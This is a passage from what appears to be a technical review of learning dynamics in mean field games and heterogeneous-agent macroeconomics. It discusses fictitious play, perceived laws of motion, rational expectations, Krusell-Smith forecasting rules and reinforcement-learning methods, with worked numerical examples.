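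This reasoning doesn't carry over well to a mean field game. Nobody in an infinite population studies one player's habits, so the player has no one to lure or deceive. It keeps changing places because the crowd it imagines moves with it. The definition of cooperation also gives odd results here. If all players shared a first guess and used the weights 1/4, 1/8, 1/16 and so on, they might all go to place 1 in every round of Example 1. They would count as cooperating even though each earned nothing.

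A more practical reason for recurrence is that the player's choice cannot converge in Example 1, so a definition that required convergence would leave the learning player without a solution.

But recurrence alone is easy to achieve, because a player with a finite number of behaviours who keeps revising forever must use at least one of them infinitely often, whatever the game. This makes it less surprising that Example 2 has uncertain equilibria but no relaxed equilibrium. The harder requirement in the definition is that the same behaviour must recur from every initial guess.

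### Testing the rule on a real population

The optimality condition compares the player's payoff with the best payoff according to its own estimate, but it does not compare that estimate with a population. A player whose learning algorithm always returned "everyone goes to place 0" would always go to place 1, which is optimal if the estimate is right. This player would satisfy both conditions exactly, but in a population of its copies everyone would go to place 1, so its estimate would always be wrong.

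We can work out from the payoffs in Example 1 how the rule would do if a population followed it, though İşeri and Bayraktar do not run this test. Suppose infinitely many players start with the same guess, use c = 0.2, and play one round after every revision. This is the second interpretation they offer for their model, in which the players really play the game.

In the long run, the players' expected share alternates between 0.444 and 0.556. Whenever it is 0.444, all of them go to place 1, and whenever it is 0.556, all of them go to place 0. The payoffs are:

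| | Payoff per round |
|---|---|
| What each learner expects | 1.11 |
| What each learner gets | 0 |
| What a single player would get by going to the other place | 2 |
| Average for a single player who always goes to place 1 | 1 |
| What everyone gets in the relaxed equilibrium | 0.5 |

The exploitability of this behaviour is 2 in every round, compared with zero in the relaxed equilibrium. A player who always went to place 1 would be alone there every second round. The learners also forecast worse than a coin toss, since in every round they assign a probability of only 0.444 to what is about to happen.

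Smaller weights do not solve the problem. With weights 1/(n + 1), the learners come to expect a payoff of 1 but still get 0. Over many rounds the average share in place 1 is one half, as in the relaxed equilibrium, but all the players are in the same place in every round.

The population would do much better if its members stopped revising at different times. Suppose the game is played only once, and each player independently stops after a number of revisions that is as likely to be odd as even. Then half of them go to each place and everyone gets 0.5. But each player's estimate includes only populations whose members all go to the same place, so it would give the actual population zero probability.

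Example 2 turns out similarly. The learners lose 1 in one round and get 0 in the next, and in every round a single player could gain 1 by doing the opposite. That is twice the average gain a single player could still make by deviating in the best possible population.

All of this is consistent with the definition, because an uncertain equilibrium describes what a player of a given design will keep doing, whether or not the player is right. İşeri and Bayraktar discuss stronger conditions for players they model individually. One requires each player's estimate to match the policies the others actually use, which brings back the Nash equilibrium when nothing else is uncertain. They do not impose such a condition on the stated mean field game. The learners in Example 1 would fail it, since their expected share stays close to one half while the true share is always 0 or 1.

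### Fictitious play

Ten years earlier, Cardaliaguet and Hadikhanloo had asked how a population could reach a mean field equilibrium, given that we can hardly expect real players to compute one. Their answer was fictitious play, which George Brown had proposed in 1951 for games with a few players. In each round, all players start with the same belief about the population flow, then compute and use their best control against it. Everyone sees the resulting flow, and the new belief is the average of all the flows seen so far.

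The latest flow therefore has a weight of 1/(n + 1) after n + 1 rounds, as in the second row of the table of weights. The players in this model observe the population, but since they are all identical, they see what İşeri and Bayraktar's player would have deduced. The players in this model respond to the average flow, whereas İşeri and Bayraktar's player averages payoffs.

Fictitious play does not always converge. Cardaliaguet and Hadikhanloo recall that Lloyd Shapley found a counterexample in a finite game, and that others had proved convergence for several classes of games. Their own paper extends one of these classes, *potential games*, to infinite populations.

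A mean field game has a potential if one function of the population distribution generates everyone's costs. With finitely many states, the cost in state x must equal the rate at which the function increases as players are added to x:

$$f(x,\mu)=\frac{\partial \mathcal{F}}{\partial \mu(x)}(\mu).$$

If the cost of being in a place is the share of players there, the potential is half the sum of the squared shares. It is lowest when players spread out evenly, which is the equilibrium. Cardaliaguet and Hadikhanloo show that a potential exists exactly when crowding effects are symmetric, meaning extra players in y raise the cost in x by as much as extra players in x raise the cost in y. Rock-paper-scissors against a random member of the population has no potential, because more rock players help paper players, while more paper players hurt rock players.

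The potential is usually not the population's total welfare. In the fishery, the potential (now something to maximise) is m − m²/2, which is highest at the equilibrium, m = 1, rather than at the planner's effort of one half.

For potential games with sufficiently smooth costs, Cardaliaguet and Hadikhanloo prove that if the players' beliefs and behaviour approach a limit along some sequence of rounds, that limit is an equilibrium. If the players also dislike crowds in the sense of Lasry and Lions, so that there is only one equilibrium, the whole process converges to it. They prove this with and without individual noise. In the case without noise, they also treat large finite populations.

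The proof shows why the weights matter. In round n, the potential falls by at least a constant times gₙ/n, apart from an error of at most a constant times 1/n². Here gₙ measures how much the newest behaviour differs from the average of past behaviour. The errors have a finite sum and the potential is bounded below, so the sum of all the gₙ/n must also be finite. Since the sum of 1/n is infinite, gₙ cannot remain above any fixed positive level. It also changes by at most a constant times 1/n per round, so returning to such a level infinitely often would make the sum of the gₙ/n infinite. Therefore gₙ goes to zero, which means that in the limit the players do what they believe the population does.

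Overshooting causes the error of order 1/n². With a constant weight c, the error would stay of order c² in every round, which fits the permanent cycle in Example 1.

Example 1 also has a potential, and under fictitious play the average share in place 1 converges to one half. But the whole population still goes to one place in each round, so gₙ does not go to zero. The theorem assumes movement costs under which a small change in belief changes behaviour only slightly, so it doesn't cover this game. Laurière and colleagues warn that this is the usual situation: the average distribution may converge to the equilibrium while the latest control does not, and anyone who wants an equilibrium control has to construct one that generates the average, which in Example 1 would be the half-and-half mixture. They also report that in some classes of games the remaining error shrinks in proportion to 1/t,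 where t is the learning time.

### Averaging controls

Meynard lets players average the controls themselves. If ᾱₙ is the control that players believe everyone uses, and αₙ is the best response to it, then

$$\bar\alpha_{n+1}=(1-\eta_n)\,\bar\alpha_n+\eta_n\,\alpha_n.$$

The idea is that people often find it easier to watch their neighbours than to observe the distribution of the whole population. A player following this rule predicts each neighbour's next path by mixing its last prediction with the path it then saw.

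The weights ηₙ must have an infinite sum, and their squares must have a finite sum. The choice 1/(n + 1) meets both requirements. The weights 1/4, 1/8, 1/16 and so on fail the requirement of an infinite sum, and a constant weight fails the one about squares. (In Example 1 the squares turn out not to matter. The estimate there converges for any weights that shrink to zero and have an infinite sum, such as 1/√(n + 1).)

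Under these conditions Meynard proves that the gap between the believed control and the best response goes to zero in potential games. The theorem allows costs to depend on what the others are doing as well as where they are, as in the fishery, where the others' effort matters. It also allows common noise, but the conclusion is then weaker, because the limits are equilibria only in a sense that specifies the joint probabilities of the shocks and the population's behaviour, but not a control for each player. If the potential is convex in the controls, the best responses converge to the only equilibrium.

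This requires each player's cost to be convex in its position and strongly convex in its control, so that a compromise between two actions has a lower cost than the average cost of the two. In Example 1, the compromise a = ½ is instead the worst choice when the population is evenly split. Players who averaged their controls would come to believe that everybody chooses ½, while their best response remained 0 or 1, and the gap would stay at one half.

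### Are the two kinds of averaging equivalent?

İşeri and Bayraktar leave open whether their rule and fictitious play are equivalent for potential games. The two rules agree in Example 1 because the player's best response depends only on the expected share, but in general they can differ, even in a one-step game.

Take the player who spends time a in a crowded place and receives a(0.3 − m²), and let m be the average time that the population spends there. This game has the potential 0.3m − m³/3. It also has only one equilibrium share, √0.3 or about 0.548, at which the place is worth neither seeking nor avoiding. Averaging populations and averaging payoffs give different thresholds for going there, 0.548 and 0.3. Let both rules start from m = 0 and use the weights 1/(n + 1):

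- Under fictitious play, the player goes when the average share is below 0.548 and stays away when it is above, so the average converges to 0.548.
- Under the update rule, the player considers only "everyone goes" and "nobody goes". It goes when the probability of "everyone goes" is below 0.3 and stays away when it is above, so this probability converges to 0.3.

The rules therefore have different limits, even in a game with a potential, a single equilibrium and players who dislike crowds. Fictitious play converges to the equilibrium share, while the limit of the update rule is how often the whole population would have to go, all at once and unpredictably, to make a single player indifferent about going.

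Even so, fictitious play is a worse guide than the update rule to what such a population would earn. If everyone followed fictitious play, all players would turn up in about 55% of the rounds and lose 0.7 each time, an average loss of 0.38 per round. Under the update rule they would turn up in 30% of the rounds and lose 0.21 on average, and in the equilibrium they would lose nothing.

The difference is due entirely to the meaning of c. İşeri and Bayraktar treat c as the probability that everyone has switched to the new response, but they mention that it could also be treated as the portion of the population that has switched. The estimate would then be a single mixed population. In this game the player would respond to the average share, as in fictitious play, and arrive at 0.548.

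*Joint Fictitious Play*, which Laurière and colleagues include in their survey, is much closer to İşeri and Bayraktar's rule and has a convergence theorem. Players respond to the total payoff that a control would have earned over the past, rather than to an average population. If everyone is told to use the best response from the same randomly chosen past moment, the result approaches a coarse correlated equilibrium, in which nobody gains by committing to a fixed control in advance. The remaining gain from committing shrinks in proportion to 1/T, where T is the length of the learning period.

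This theorem applies to learning in continuous time, and Example 1 shows that it can fail for a player who revises in separate steps. In the example, everyone is in place 0 in half of the recorded rounds and in place 1 in the other half. However many rounds have passed, a player who follows the crowd's reasoning earns 0, while one who commits to place 1 earns an average of 1. This is probably because players who learn continuously can stay exactly indifferent between the two places and randomise, which splits the crowd. A player who revises in steps always prefers one place, and all its copies choose the same one.

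## What if the player tracks only a few numbers, such as prices?

İşeri and Bayraktar's player has to imagine whole populations, because anything about the others might affect its payoff. In many economic models, other households affect a household only through a few prices. A household deciding how much to save cares about the interest rate and its wage, but not about who owns the rest of the country's wealth. It could ignore the population and forecast the prices directly. *Mean Field Games without Rational Expectations* (Moll and Ryzhik, 2025) works out the game that results when households do this.

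In their main example, a country's output is z√(KL), where z is productivity, K is the average wealth of the households and L is their average labour income. The interest rate r and the wage w are what one more unit of K or L would add to output:

$$r=\frac z2\sqrt{\frac LK},\qquad w=\frac z2\sqrt{\frac KL}.$$

Even with millions of households, each one needs only two numbers, the current interest rate and wage, to work out what it can afford today. Planning ahead is harder because it also requires future interest rates and wages.

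### Where the standard equations assume rational expectations

Players have *rational expectations* if they forecast with the true probabilities of the model they live in. The economist John Muth introduced this assumption in 1961. Rationality in economics means only that a player maximises something, so a player who makes the best choice given a wrong forecast is rational but does not have rational expectations. Moll and Ryzhik think Herbert Simon's term "model-consistent expectations" is arguably a better name.

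To see where the assumption enters, let A(x, y) be the probability that a player in state x moves to state y, given the control that everybody actually uses. Let B(x, y) be the probability that the representative player believes others have of making this move. At date t the player sees the population μ_t and forecasts

$$\hat\mu_{s+1}(y)=\sum_x\hat\mu_s(x)\,B(x,y),\qquad \hat\mu_t=\mu_t,$$

while the real population moves by the same rule with A in place of B.

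Rational expectations means that B = A. Forecasts made at different dates then agree with each other and with what happens. Moll and Ryzhik show that their equations reduce in this case to the standard pair, one solved backwards for the values and one solved forwards for the population. The standard pair uses a single process for both the player's forecast and the population's actual movement, so the assumption is easy to miss. A player who thinks that nobody will move has B(x, x) = 1, and its forecast for next year changes whenever it looks at the population again.

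Rational expectations is a demanding assumption, because A contains everyone's control in every state. A household with rational expectations knows how much a rich pensioner and a poor student each save, and uses this to forecast its own mortgage rate.

Moll and Ryzhik slightly overstate the case when they say that all the mean field games they know of in the mathematical literature assume rational expectations. In Cardaliaguet and Hadikhanloo's fictitious play, players respond to an average of past flows, which is usually the wrong forecast for the current round. But those players replay the entire game in every round, whereas Moll and Ryzhik's players learn during a single run of it.

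### The master equation

With common noise there are many possible population flows, so a player with rational expectations needs a plan for every population that might arise. Its value then depends on the entire distribution:

$$V_t(x,z,\mu)=\max_a\Big\{F\big(x,z,a,P(\mu,z)\big)+\mathbb E\big[V_{t+1}(x',z',\mu')\big]\Big\}.$$

Here z is the common shock, P(μ, z) gives the prices, and μ′ is the next population distribution when everybody acts optimally. This is the *master equation*, which mathematicians have nicknamed the "Monster equation" because μ can take so many numbers to describe. For example, if a household can have any of 200 levels of wealth and 3 levels of income, there are 600 possible states, and describing a distribution over them takes 599 numbers. A table that allowed only two values for each number would have about 10¹⁸⁰ entries.

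The equation does not become simpler when payoffs depend on the population only through two prices, because today's prices are not enough to forecast tomorrow's. Suppose two countries have the same productivity and the same average labour income. In one, every household owns 10. In the other, half the households own 20 and the rest own nothing. Average wealth is 10 in both, so they have the same interest rate and wage. Suppose also that households with at least 15 keep 90% of their wealth until next year, while all others keep half. Average wealth then falls to 5 in the equal country and to 9 in the unequal one, and next year's interest rate is about a third higher in the equal country.

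To forecast next year's interest rate, a household must know this year's distribution of wealth. To forecast the rate two years ahead, it must forecast next year's distribution, and so on. A variable is *Markov* if its past values don't help to forecast it once its present value is known. The distribution and the common shock are jointly Markov, but prices generally are not. Players with rational expectations therefore have to forecast the distribution, even though they don't care about the distribution itself.

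Moll and Ryzhik find it self-evident that real households don't solve the master equation. They add that solving it would not even be wise unless everyone else did too, because the solution is the best response to a population whose members all solve it. A household surrounded by people with cruder forecasts would be responding to the wrong population.

### A player that learns to forecast prices

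In the model that Moll and Ryzhik propose, players use a *perceived law of motion*, an equation with estimated parameters θ that predicts the next price from the current one. A linear version is

$$\hat p_{s+1}=\theta_0+\theta_1\,\hat p_s .$$

The player predicts that the next price will be θ₀ + θ₁p, where p is the current price. With θ₀ = 0.2 and θ₁ = 0.8, a player who sees a price of 2 expects it to fall to 1.8, then to 1.64, and eventually to 1. The player can also track several prices.

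Moll and Ryzhik write the model in continuous time and then again in steps. Without common noise, each step goes as follows:

1. The players see today's price, which follows from the actual population: p_t = P(μ_t).
2. They put this price and their current estimate θ_t into the perceived law of motion, and compute a forecast for every later date.
3. They work out their best control against the forecast prices, backwards from the horizon. In this calculation they treat θ_t as final, although they will revise it at the next step.
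4. They carry out only today's part of this plan. The population moves according to the true transition probabilities, which may differ from anything the players had in mind.
5. The new population produces a new price, usually not the one they forecast.
6. They use the observed prices to update θ and start again.

The updating rule might be *least squares*, which picks the parameters that minimize the sum of squared past forecast errors. Moll and Ryzhik write the rule as a function of the latest price and the old estimate. This is shorthand, because a player who fits a slope must also remember the previous price and a few running sums. In the simplest case, the player expects a constant price and estimates it by averaging all prices so far.

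The modeller can solve this model in a single pass from the first date to the last, without the repeated guessing of the fixed-point search that the known-parameter model needs. This works because the backward calculation at each date uses only forecasts, which come from past prices.

That single pass can still be slow, because the players solve a new planning problem at every date. In a game with 128 steps, they make 128 backward steps at the first date, 127 at the second and so on, for a total of 8,256. One round of the usual guess-and-repeat method takes 128 backward steps, so without common noise the learning model saves work only if the usual method needs more than about 65 rounds. With common noise, the alternative is to solve the master equation, and the learning model saves a great deal of work.

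Moll and Ryzhik recommend simulating the game and solving the planning problem only for the values of θ that occur. This is possible because a player who treats θ as final can find the solution for one θ without the solution for any other. For two prices, a linear law in which each price may depend on both has six parameters, so solving in advance for ten possible values of each parameter would mean a million planning problems. Their approach also works with common noise, where the value depends on the player's own state, the shock, the prices and θ, but no longer on the distribution.

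### A market that may or may not settle

A market for a single crop shows what learning can and cannot do. Growers must plant before they know the price. The higher the price p̂ they forecast, the more they plant, and the lower the price turns out to be:

$$p=3-2\hat p .$$

A price of 1 is the only forecast that comes true when growers act on it. Growers with rational expectations would forecast 1 from the start.

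Let the growers instead move their forecast a fraction c of the way towards each price they observe. If the forecast is too high by e, the price is too low by 2e, so the gap between forecast and price is 3e and the next forecast is off by

$$e-3ce=(1-3c)\,e .$$

Every year multiplies the error by 1 − 3c. The growers approach the self-confirming price if this factor lies between −1 and 1, which means that c must be between 0 and 2/3. Starting from a forecast of 1.5, they get these results:

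| Fraction c | Forecasts in years 1 to 5 | In the long run |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1.5, 1.2, 1.08, 1.032, 1.013 | settles at 1 |
| 2/3 | 1.5, 0.5, 1.5, 0.5, 1.5 | alternates forever |
| 1 | 1.5, 0, 3, −3, 9 | swings ever more widely |
| 1/2, 1/3, 1/4, … | 1.5, 0.75, 1, 1, 1 | settles at 1 |

With c = 1, the growers expect last year's price. After a year with a price of 0 they plant very little, which drives the price up to 3, and then they plant far too much. The negative numbers only mean that a straight line no longer describes the market sensibly. The forecast in the last row, a plain average of the initial guess and all prices so far, reaches exactly 1 in the third year because a fraction of 1/3 happens to cancel the error.

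Slower learning doesn't always help. Suppose buyers of a collectible pay more when they expect a higher price, so that p = 2p̂ − 1. The self-confirming price is again 1, but a forecast of 1.1 produces a price of 1.2, so the forecast seems to have been too low. The error grows by the factor 1 + c every year, however small c is. Moll and Ryzhik aim to formulate learning models, and they do not prove that their players' forecasts converge. These two markets show that no convergence theorem could hold for every price rule.

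The crop market also illustrates their warning about being the only one with rational habits. If the other growers all forecast 1.5, the price will be 0, so a grower who works out the equilibrium and forecasts 1 will also be wrong.

### Players who foresee their own learning, and players who disagree

The players described so far revise θ at every step but plan as if they will never revise it again. Economists have also studied players who take their own future learning into account. Such a player includes the updating rule in its planning problem and treats θ as another state that changes over time. This takes more computation, because the plan for one value of θ now depends on the plans for all the values θ might move to. The modeller can no longer solve only for the values that actually occur.

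How much anticipating its own learning changes a player's behaviour depends on the perceived law of motion. A player who fully trusts a law without random shocks expects no forecast errors. If it revises its estimate θ only in response to errors, it also expects no revisions, so it plans like a player who ignores learning. Anticipating learning matters when the law includes shocks, because the player then knows that chance will sometimes push its estimate up or down and may want to save in case that happens.

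The player cannot speed up its own learning, though, because a grower too small to affect prices gets the same information from them whatever it plants.

Players may also disagree about future prices. Households and firms disagree widely about them in surveys, and Moll and Ryzhik call this one of the most prevalent findings about expectations. In their extension, each player has its own forecasting parameters θ, and its learning may depend on its own state. For example, people who have just lost their jobs might revise their forecasts faster. The modeller must then track the share of players with each combination of state and θ. İşeri and Bayraktar's candidate populations are similar, but with a player's control in place of θ.

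Such differences can matter even when they seem to average out. Suppose half of the crop growers use c = 1 and the other half use c = 0.2, and the price now depends on the average forecast. The average c is 0.6, and if all growers used that value, the market would settle, since their error would be multiplied by −0.8 each year. In the mixed market, errors eventually change sign and grow by about 12% every year, because the fast half overreacts by more than the slow half can offset. A modeller who used one representative grower with the average c would wrongly predict that the market would settle.

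### Krusell and Smith's forecasting rule

Economists used perceived laws of motion in models with many unequal households long before anyone called these models mean field games. *Income and Wealth Heterogeneity in the Macroeconomy* (Krusell and Smith, 1998) studies households that risk losing their jobs in an economy that switches at random between good and bad times. The households forecast only the average of wealth, K, rather than its whole distribution. This average is also the economy's capital stock.

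The procedure is a loop. Krusell and Smith guessed the coefficients of a forecasting rule and solved the households' savings problem as if the rule were true. They then simulated the economy for a long time, fitted the rule to the simulated data by least squares, and repeated everything with the new coefficients until these stopped changing. They arrived at

$$\log K'=\begin{cases}0.095+0.962\,\log K & \text{in good times},\\ 0.085+0.965\,\log K & \text{in bad times},\end{cases}$$

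where K′ is average wealth in the next quarter. If good times lasted forever, K would approach 12.2, and in permanent bad times it would approach 11.3. The fit is almost perfect, with an R² of 0.999998 in both cases, so the rule misses only about two millionths of the variation in log K′.

The average works well because most households save nearly the same share of an extra dollar. The very poor do not, but they own too little to affect the total. In the two countries described earlier, saving rates depended strongly on wealth, so a rule based on the average would have failed.

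The fit is a little less impressive than it looks, because each of these forecasts covers one quarter and starts from the true capital stock. A household planning for retirement must apply the rule many times in a row. With a slope of 0.962, an error of 0.01% in the same direction every quarter would build up to about 0.26%.

Moll and Ryzhik's players estimate the same kind of rule, also by least squares, but they do so while the model runs. They start with poor coefficients and improve them as they observe a history that their own mistakes affect. Krusell and Smith repeated the estimation outside the model until the rule fitted, so their households use the final coefficients from the first day.

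### Learning a savings rule directly from simulated prices

Yang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Structural Reinforcement Learning for Heterogeneous Agent Macroeconomics*, drop the perceived law of motion too, so their households have no equation for prices. Instead, households look for the savings rule that does best on average over many simulated price histories. This is *reinforcement learning*, the branch of machine learning in which a program learns what to do by trying actions and seeing the results. The method is "structural" because households know their own budgets and income risks, and treat only the rest of the economy as unknown.

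The savings rule may depend on a household's own wealth and income, the current shock and current prices, but not on the distribution or past prices. In one of the models, households lend to each other and the interest rate has to balance lending with borrowing. The rule in that model is a table covering every combination of 200 levels of wealth, 3 incomes, 30 levels of the common shock and 20 interest rates. A computer can easily handle the resulting 360,000 entries.

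In each round, the program simulates 512 histories of an economy in which everybody follows the current table. It then changes the table slightly in the direction that would have raised the average household's lifetime satisfaction. While doing so, it holds the simulated prices fixed. This builds in the insignificance assumption, so a household that saves more does not expect the interest rate to fall.

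The table also makes the interest rate easy to find. It lists each household's saving at every possible rate, so the program can add up all households' saving at each rate and pick the rate at which the total is zero. Other methods typically search for this rate separately in every simulated period. Yang and colleagues recall that the organisers of a comparison project published in 2010 asked several teams to solve a model of this type, and none succeeded.

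Solving it took an average of 75 seconds over ten runs on a single graphics processor. The Krusell-Smith model took 57 seconds. A third model, in which firms find it costly to change their prices and learn alongside the households, took 200 seconds.

To check the accuracy of their results for the Krusell-Smith model, Yang and colleagues compared them with a solution that uses the whole distribution. Given the same starting distribution and the same shocks, total consumption and capital followed nearly identical paths in both. For the lending model, they let households remember last year's interest rate as well, which hardly changed their consumption.

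The first comparison is an easy test of the idea that prices are enough. In the Krusell-Smith model, a household that sees both the wage and the return on capital can calculate average wealth exactly, because the ratio of the two prices depends on nothing else that varies. With the output formula of Moll and Ryzhik, for example, w/r = K/L. The household can then calculate productivity from either price, so it has everything that Krusell and Smith's households used in their nearly perfect rule. The test of last year's interest rate is more informative, because a household can infer much less about the population from a single interest rate, but it adds only one year of memory.

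Yang and colleagues also argue that the distribution of wealth matters for the economy as a whole. They find that total consumption in the Krusell-Smith model ranges from about 1.24 to 1.6 in periods with nearly the same productivity, and attribute this to shifts in the distribution. But average wealth also differs between these periods, and it would change consumption even if all households were equally rich, so the range is weak evidence about the effect of inequality.

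Chance affects the results most for very rich households, which the simulations rarely include. With 512 histories, the ten runs gave very similar solutions for what most households should do, but less similar ones for the very rich. With only 24 histories of the Krusell-Smith economy, the runs differed much more. Rawat (2026), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics*, warns more generally that such algorithms can settle on poor solutions without any sign of a problem, so similar results across runs are useful but not conclusive evidence.

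### Adding a memory of past prices

If prices are not Markov, remembering past prices should help. *Recurrent Structural Policy Gradient for Partially Observable Mean Field Games* (2026) extends the method with a neural network that condenses all past prices into a short list of numbers. All players see the same prices, so they share one memory, which keeps the model manageable. If every player also remembered its own past, the modeller would have to track how many players have each possible history, and the number of histories grows exponentially.

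In special cases, a player can do worse by ignoring its own past. Suppose a hidden shock either makes all players switch between two places at every step or keeps them where they are. If half of them start in each place, the split stays even either way, so observing it reveals nothing about the shock. A player who remembers its previous place knows the shock, but one who knows only its present place has to guess.

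The main economic test resembles the Krusell-Smith model and has 128 steps and 1,000 combinations of wealth and income. The players see the interest rate and the wage, but not the date. Across ten random seeds, the versions with and without memory were about equally exploitable by the end. Both learned roughly ten times as fast as methods that also treat the players' own circumstances as unknown. Only the players with memory spent their savings as the end approached, which raised the interest rate and lowered the wage.

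Players who fail to anticipate the end of the game are no more exploitable than the others, probably because of discounting. Each step counts for 5% less than the one before, so a payoff at the last step has only about 0.14% of the weight of one at the first, and mistakes there barely reduce the player's total discounted payoff.

The experiment also does not show that memory improved price forecasts. The players could not see the date, so they needed memory to know how much time had passed, and showing them the date might have worked just as well. The same is true of a beach game in which a bar may close halfway through. Players with memory moved away just before the possible closing time, while the others did not.

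Memory has a larger role in a third game, where a common force pushes all players one way during the first eight steps and the opposite way after step 20. The players do not know the direction in advance, but a player who remembers the first push can predict the second. Players without memory did badly in this game too.

### Arbitrary rules, lasting errors and changes of policy

An advantage of rational expectations is that the modeller doesn't have to choose how the players forecast, because they are assumed to forecast correctly. Without that assumption, the modeller must choose among many possible forecasting rules, deciding which prices the players watch, how far back they look, what form their equation takes and how quickly they revise it. In the crop market, the choice between c = 0.2 and c = 1 determines whether there is a stable price.

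The natural reply is to choose the rule that people actually use, which surveys and experiments can help identify. Yang and colleagues cite evidence that people give too much weight to events they have lived through. But they do not build this evidence into their model, and they say their algorithm is a method of computation, not a realistic account of how people learn. Moll and Ryzhik hope that learning models will be both easier to solve and more realistic, but so far there is much better evidence that they are easier to solve.

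Beliefs can also stay wrong forever. Suppose demand for the crop is high in even years and low in odd years, so that when growers forecast a price of p̂, the actual price is 4 − 2p̂ in even years and 2 − 2p̂ in odd years. Growers who expect a constant price and estimate it by averaging past prices will end up forecasting 1. The actual price then alternates between 2 and 0, so their forecast is right on average but wrong every year. More price data will not correct it, because their model doesn't distinguish even years from odd ones. Growers who did distinguish them would forecast 1.33 for even years and 0.67 for odd years and be right both times, and the price would swing only a third as widely.

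Economists call such an outcome a *restricted perceptions equilibrium*. The players do as well as they can with the information they use, and their beliefs are consistent with the data as seen through that information. Yang and colleagues also compute this kind of equilibrium. They can defend it by checking that more information would change little, as they did with last year's interest rate, but they have to repeat the check for every new model. In the crop market, a player who looked at last year's price would see the whole pattern.

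Robert Lucas made the best-known objection to fixed forecasting rules in 1976, when he argued that people change their expectations when the government changes its policy. A model with fixed beliefs will therefore give misleading comparisons of policies. Suppose a government programme shifts the crop market to p = 6 − 2p̂, which raises the self-confirming price from 1 to 2. Growers with fixed beliefs would keep forecasting 1 even though they saw a price of 4 every year.

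Learning answers much of this *Lucas critique*. With c = 0.2, the growers raise their forecast from 1 to 1.6 and then to 1.84, while the price falls from 4 to 2.8 and then to 2.32. Under rational expectations they would forecast 2 at once, which is also hard to believe for a new policy. Growers who average all past prices adjust much more slowly. After a hundred years of records, they would need about 26 more years to halve their error, because the shrinking weights that help a forecast settle also slow its response to a reform.

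Yang and colleagues deal with a new policy differently, by running the simulations again and finding a new savings rule. Their households therefore respond to the policy, but the model doesn't describe how they behave during the transition. Moll and Ryzhik's model does, but it uses an updating rule that the policy itself might change. For example, growers who have been through several reforms may start to pay more attention to the latest price, but the model has no mechanism that would raise their c.

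## How can players estimate the population from what they observe?

Growers and households can forecast from prices, which are public, but nobody publishes the distribution of traffic over a whole city. A driver knows which streets they have used and can see the cars nearby. They can estimate the citywide distribution by treating their own movements as a sample or by exchanging information with other drivers.

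### One player's history as a sample

Zhang, Chen and Di (2024), in *A Single Online Agent Can Efficiently Learn Mean Field Games*, study a game that never ends, in which each step counts for a fraction γ of the one before. They look for an equilibrium where the population distribution has stopped changing. Their player does not know how its actions affect its movement, and nobody tells it where the others are. It keeps two tables. Q(s, a) estimates the total future payoff from taking action a in state s, and M(s) estimates the share of the population in state s. The player learns in rounds of T steps:

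1. At the start of a round, it makes a copy of M, which stays fixed until the round ends.
2. In state s, it takes an action a, moves to a new state s′ and receives the payoff r that a would earn if the population were distributed as in the copy.
3. It moves Q(s, a) a small fraction of the way towards r + γQ(s′, a′), where a′ is an action for the new state.
4. It moves M a fraction β of the way towards the state it has just reached:

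$$M\leftarrow M+\beta\,(\delta_{s'}-M),$$

where δ_{s′} is 1 at s′ and 0 everywhere else.

5. In one version, the player keeps the same behaviour until the end of the round. In the other, it adjusts its behaviour after every step, so that actions with higher Q become more likely.
6. After T steps, it starts a new round with the new tables.

If β takes the values 1, ½, ⅓ and so on, M is the share of the round so far that the player has spent in each state. A player who visits states 1, 0, 1 and 1 estimates the share in state 1 as 1, 0.5, 0.67 and 0.75. Because payoffs depend only on the fixed copy, the player's own moves never change the crowd it faces. The player can therefore update both tables at similar speeds, whereas the program of Angiuli and colleagues had to update its population estimate much more slowly than its values.

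A player can estimate how the population is distributed from its own past if, in the long run, the share of time it spends in each state matches the share of players there. Suppose that at each step players in state 0 move to state 1 with probability 0.3, and players in state 1 move back with probability 0.1. The population distribution stops changing when the two flows are equal, which happens when 75% of the players are in state 1. Any single player also spends 75% of its time in state 1 in the long run, wherever it starts. Mathematicians call a process *ergodic* if long-run time shares match population shares in this way. For this to happen, players must use the same control and be able to reach every state, and the effect of their starting state must fade over time.

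The argument assumes that the population's distribution doesn't change over time. In a finite-horizon game it may change, and playing the game once gives the player only one observation for each time. To estimate the distribution at each time, the player would have to replay the game many times, as the program of Angiuli and colleagues does.

Zhang and colleagues prove that halving the error in M takes roughly four times as many steps. They assume that repeated best responses would converge anyway, that the player forgets its starting point at a steady rate however it behaves, and that its behaviour changes smoothly with Q. The smoothness condition is so strict that, with ten states, ten actions and γ = 0.9, the player's action probabilities in a state can shift by at most half a percentage point in total, whatever it learns. A player who always picks the action with the highest Q changes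 its behaviour in jumps, so it cannot meet the condition unless every action has the same effect on its movement.

The simulations are therefore more persuasive than the theorem. In one, drivers on a ring road with 50 positions choose among 50 speeds and prefer to slow down where traffic is dense. In the other, drivers cross a network of 24 junctions and 74 road segments modelled on Sioux Falls, and start again when they arrive. Over ten runs of each, the single player came about as close to the equilibrium as the standard method, which is given all the rules.

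### When one history misleads

A player who rarely moves learns little about the population from each step. Suppose a player switches between two places with probability 0.01 per step. In 100 steps, the player switches about once, and so may spend nearly all that time in one place even though the population is evenly split. 10,000 consecutive steps give about as much information about the split as 100 independent observations.

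The player's behaviour also changes as it learns. If it spends 20% of its first thousand steps in place 1, and then finds a better policy and spends 80% of the next thousand there, the average over both periods is 50%, which describes neither policy. Zhang and colleagues therefore start a new average in every round. *Oracle-free Reinforcement Learning in Mean-Field Games along a Single Sample Path* (Zaman, Koppel and colleagues, 2022) divides learning into episodes and lowers the learning rates so quickly within each one that the policy hardly changes.

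Zaman and colleagues also use the record differently. Their player counts moves instead of visits, and estimates the probability of going from state i to state j as

$$\hat P(i,j)=\frac{N(i,j)+1/S}{N(i)+1},$$

where N(i) is the number of visits to i, N(i, j) the number of those that led to j, and S the number of states. With two states, nine visits and three moves, the estimate is 0.35. The player then uses these probabilities to move its population estimate forward.

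Counting moves helps when players never stay put. If everybody starts in place 0 and switches at every step, the whole population is always in one place. Counting one player's visits would give an even split between the two places, but counting its moves correctly shows that everyone switches. Zaman and colleagues need only assume that some policy leads from any state to any other, rather than that all policies mix well. Their guarantee is weaker, since halving the error takes about sixteen times as many steps. They also need players to randomise enough for repeated responses to converge, but more randomising may take the result further from a true equilibrium.

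With common noise, players can no longer estimate the current population distribution by averaging over their own histories. Suppose the weather sends everyone to place 0 or everyone to place 1 each day, with equal probability. The fraction of days a player has spent at place 1 will approach 50%, but the share of the population there on any given day is either 0% or 100%, so a longer record will not help. The player's current location is a better guide, because everyone else is there too.

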